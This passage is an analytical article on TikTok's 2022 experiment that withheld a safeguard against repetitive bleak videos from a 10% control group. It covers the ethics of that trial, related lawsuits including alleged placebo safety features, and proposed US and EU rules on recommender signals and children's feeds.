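TikTok can randomly assign real users to different versions of its feed, which outsiders can't do, and it did so to test a safeguard against repeated exposure. In December 2021 the company announced that it was testing ways to "interrupt repetitive patterns" of videos on subjects such as extreme dieting and loneliness. By early 2022 it had given the new version to 90% of its American users and kept the other 10%, about 15 million people, on the old version as a control group.

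Carville revealed this in a feature of 4 August 2026, which draws on a confidential document from March 2023. In it, TikTok's staff explained the decision as a "delicate balance" between keeping users safe and being able to measure how the change affected the number of people who open the app on a given day. TikTok told Businessweek that the test was a routine check of whether safety changes worked as intended.

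TikTok has not published the results, so outsiders don't know how much the safeguard reduced repetition or whether it made people use the app less. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked for the complete results by 1 September. They also asked whether TikTok had ever dropped or changed a safety feature because of its effect on engagement.

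The size of the control group gives some indication of what TikTok wanted to learn. Suppose 150 million people use the app, 60% of them open it on a given day, and TikTok compares a single day's figures. The table shows the smallest difference in daily use that TikTok would then have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level.

| People without the safeguard | Share of users | Smallest detectable difference in daily use |
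|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 10% | 0.04 percentage points |
| 1.5 million | 1% | 0.11 percentage points |
| 150,000 | 0.1% | 0.35 percentage points |

Checking whether the safeguard reduced exposure would have taken far fewer than 15 million people. If bleak videos dominated the feeds of 1% of users without the safeguard and 0.8% with it, a control group of about 20,000 would be enough to detect the difference. A group of 15 million is more useful for detecting very small changes in use. TikTok may also have wanted to study rare outcomes or small groups of users, or may have used its standard percentage.

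The document was a review of the account of a 16-year-old in New York state who died by suicide in February 2022, less than a month after TikTok had randomly assigned him to the control group. Staff analysed 7,563 videos that the app had shown him in his last two weeks. Of these, 73% had themes such as mental health struggles, suicide awareness or sadness over a breakup, but did not break TikTok's rules. Almost 10% more broke the rules. Staff also noted that his searches for songs about loneliness and hopelessness had probably led the algorithm to recommend more such content.

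The review can't show that the feed caused his death or that the safeguard would have prevented it. In 2023 TikTok told Congress that it did not believe use of its platform had caused anyone to take their own life. But the figures support the Commission's decision to look beyond rule-breaking videos, because removing all of those would have left about seven-eighths of the videos on these themes.

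### Whether the trial was ethical

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has added the trial to a lawsuit against TikTok. She argues that the company gave the control group an experience it had "made less safe by design", as Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports. TikTok denies this, saying that some users in its tests "continued to receive the original experience", so in its view it took nothing away from them.

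A company needs a comparison group to find out whether a safeguard works. The senators call such testing common practice, but they object to measuring how much safety reduces engagement and to including children in the tests. A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team told Businessweek that the control group was much too large and should have excluded minors, and that the test should have excluded dangerous content such as suicide videos.

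Doctors accept trials that withhold a treatment when they don't know whether it helps, but TikTok seems to have had little doubt that its safeguard would help. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* points out that launching a feature to nearly everyone suggests the company already expected it to be an improvement. Participants in a medical trial also give their consent, whereas TikTok did not mention the control group when it announced the safeguard.

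The internal review recommended shrinking the group to less than 1% of users and cutting each person's time in it from up to a year to seven days. An update warned that even a group one-tenth the size had left at least 1.8 million Americans at risk. TikTok says it has since refined its tests but has not explained how. Seven-day tests would limit each person's risk but would miss slow effects, such as the one Facebook saw only after two years without its quality terms.

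The accusations against TikTok are in some tension. The withheld safeguard appears to be an early form of the dispersion that the Commission now calls ineffective. If it never did much, the control group lost little by going without it. If it worked well, withholding it was more serious, and the Commission's finding needs some explanation, such as a later change to the feed. The unpublished results could help settle this.

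New York also alleges that TikTok tested fake versions of its refresh tool. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that thousands of people, including teenagers, turned the tool on in 2023 and believed it was working, but their feeds did not change. The lawsuit alleges that TikTok compared them with users of the real tool to study time on the site and advertising revenue. A placebo can separate the effect of a new feed from the effect of pressing a button, but these users had asked for a different feed, and the company ignored the request without telling them. One product manager objected internally that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give people control. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests features to understand how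 they work.

### Rules for ranking signals

The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision.

The word "solely" could let a platform give survey answers 1% of the weight and engagement 99%, and argue that it complied. TikTok already adds predicted survey answers to its ranking score, and X subtracts points for predicted reports and mutes. To change what children see, the final law would have to set a minimum influence for stated preferences or require a measurable result. Platforms would also have to know which of their users are children.

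Under the DSA, very large platforms must already offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. TikTok's version shows popular videos instead of personalised ones. It doesn't show someone more dieting videos because they lingered on one, so it removes the main cause of a personal rabbit hole. It also removes the personalisation that most people use TikTok for, and it strengthens popularity bias. Because users have to switch it on, it will probably help few of those who most need it, just as few people used Meta's option to hide like counts.

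The right to avoid profiling may also conflict with the Commission's demand for explicit preferences. A feed that remembers a user's request for more gardening videos and fewer diet tips still uses personal data about their interests, so it might count as profiling.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* proposes to regulate what recommenders are optimised for. Platforms would optimise for long-term user value, meaning what people would want on reflection, and minors would get such a feed by default. Platforms would also disclose more about how their recommenders work, including what they measure. They could use viewing time as long as the results served their users, so the proposal avoids the difficulty of separating explicit signals from implicit ones.

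*Better Feeds* also calls for long-running experiments that keep some users off new versions of a feed, so that platforms can measure lasting effects. TikTok's control group was such an experiment. Safeguards would have to distinguish the recommended experiments from TikTok's. A platform could leave children out, avoid withholding features that protect people from serious harm, keep the groups small, stop early if harm appeared, and publish the results. If regulators condemned every control group, it would be harder to find out whether any remedy works.

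The United States has been moving towards a more general duty. The Kids Online Safety Act, a Senate bill, would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as anxiety, depression and compulsive use. A Senate committee advanced it on 5 August 2026, the day after the Businessweek feature appeared. The House of Representatives passed its own bill in June, also called the KIDS Act but unrelated to the European proposal. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) reports that the House removed the duty of care over concerns about free speech.

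American states have put more immediate pressure on TikTok. In September it agreed to pay Alabama up to $300 million and to change how the app works for teenagers there. European officials said that settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their case. Meta has settled with nearly every state for up to $18 billion. According to Claims Journal, $5.3 billion of that depends on whether TikTok and Snap agree to similar changes and make comparable contributions.

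### Free expression, vague duties and proof of harm

Because the videos are lawful, some critics see any official pressure to show fewer of them as a restriction on speech. PPC Land notes that the US government has criticised the EU's actions against technology companies as censorship and threatened tariffs. The Commission can reply that every video would remain available, but demotion still reduces creators' audiences. A crude limit on sad subjects could also hide videos from suicide survivors and awareness campaigns, which made up part of that 73% and may be the most useful videos in the feed for some viewers.

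In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated platforms' selection of posts under their own content standards as protected expression, but left open the status of feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. A platform that says its ranker only reflects what people watch may therefore have a weaker free speech defence than one that ranks by editorial values. TikTok is testing this protection in California, where it wants to stop the state from enforcing parts of its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, according to MLex's *TikTok files amended complaint against California social media law*. Twenty-five other states and the District of Columbia support California, according to the States of New York et al.'s *Brief for the States of New York*.

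The European findings also don't give TikTok's engineers a clear target. Twenty dieting videos may be too many for one viewer but useful to another who is recovering from surgery, so no single limit suits both. Engineers can't run the Commission's secret tests before launching a change, so they may learn only from a later investigation that the change was not enough. A published benchmark would be fairer, but companies would soon optimise for it. The Commission could compromise by publishing what the tests measure while keeping the test accounts and videos secret.

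The weakest part of the case is the evidence that repeated exposure harms people's health. Tests with automated accounts can't measure effects on health, and a panel of psychiatrists can judge a sequence of videos to be risky without showing how often it does harm. People who already feel low may also seek out sad videos, so their viewing and mood could be linked even if the videos had no effect. Testing whether the videos cause harm would require comparing people randomly assigned to receive more of them with people assigned to receive fewer. If the safeguard reduced exposure, TikTok's trial created such a comparison among millions of users, although TikTok may never have measured how they felt.
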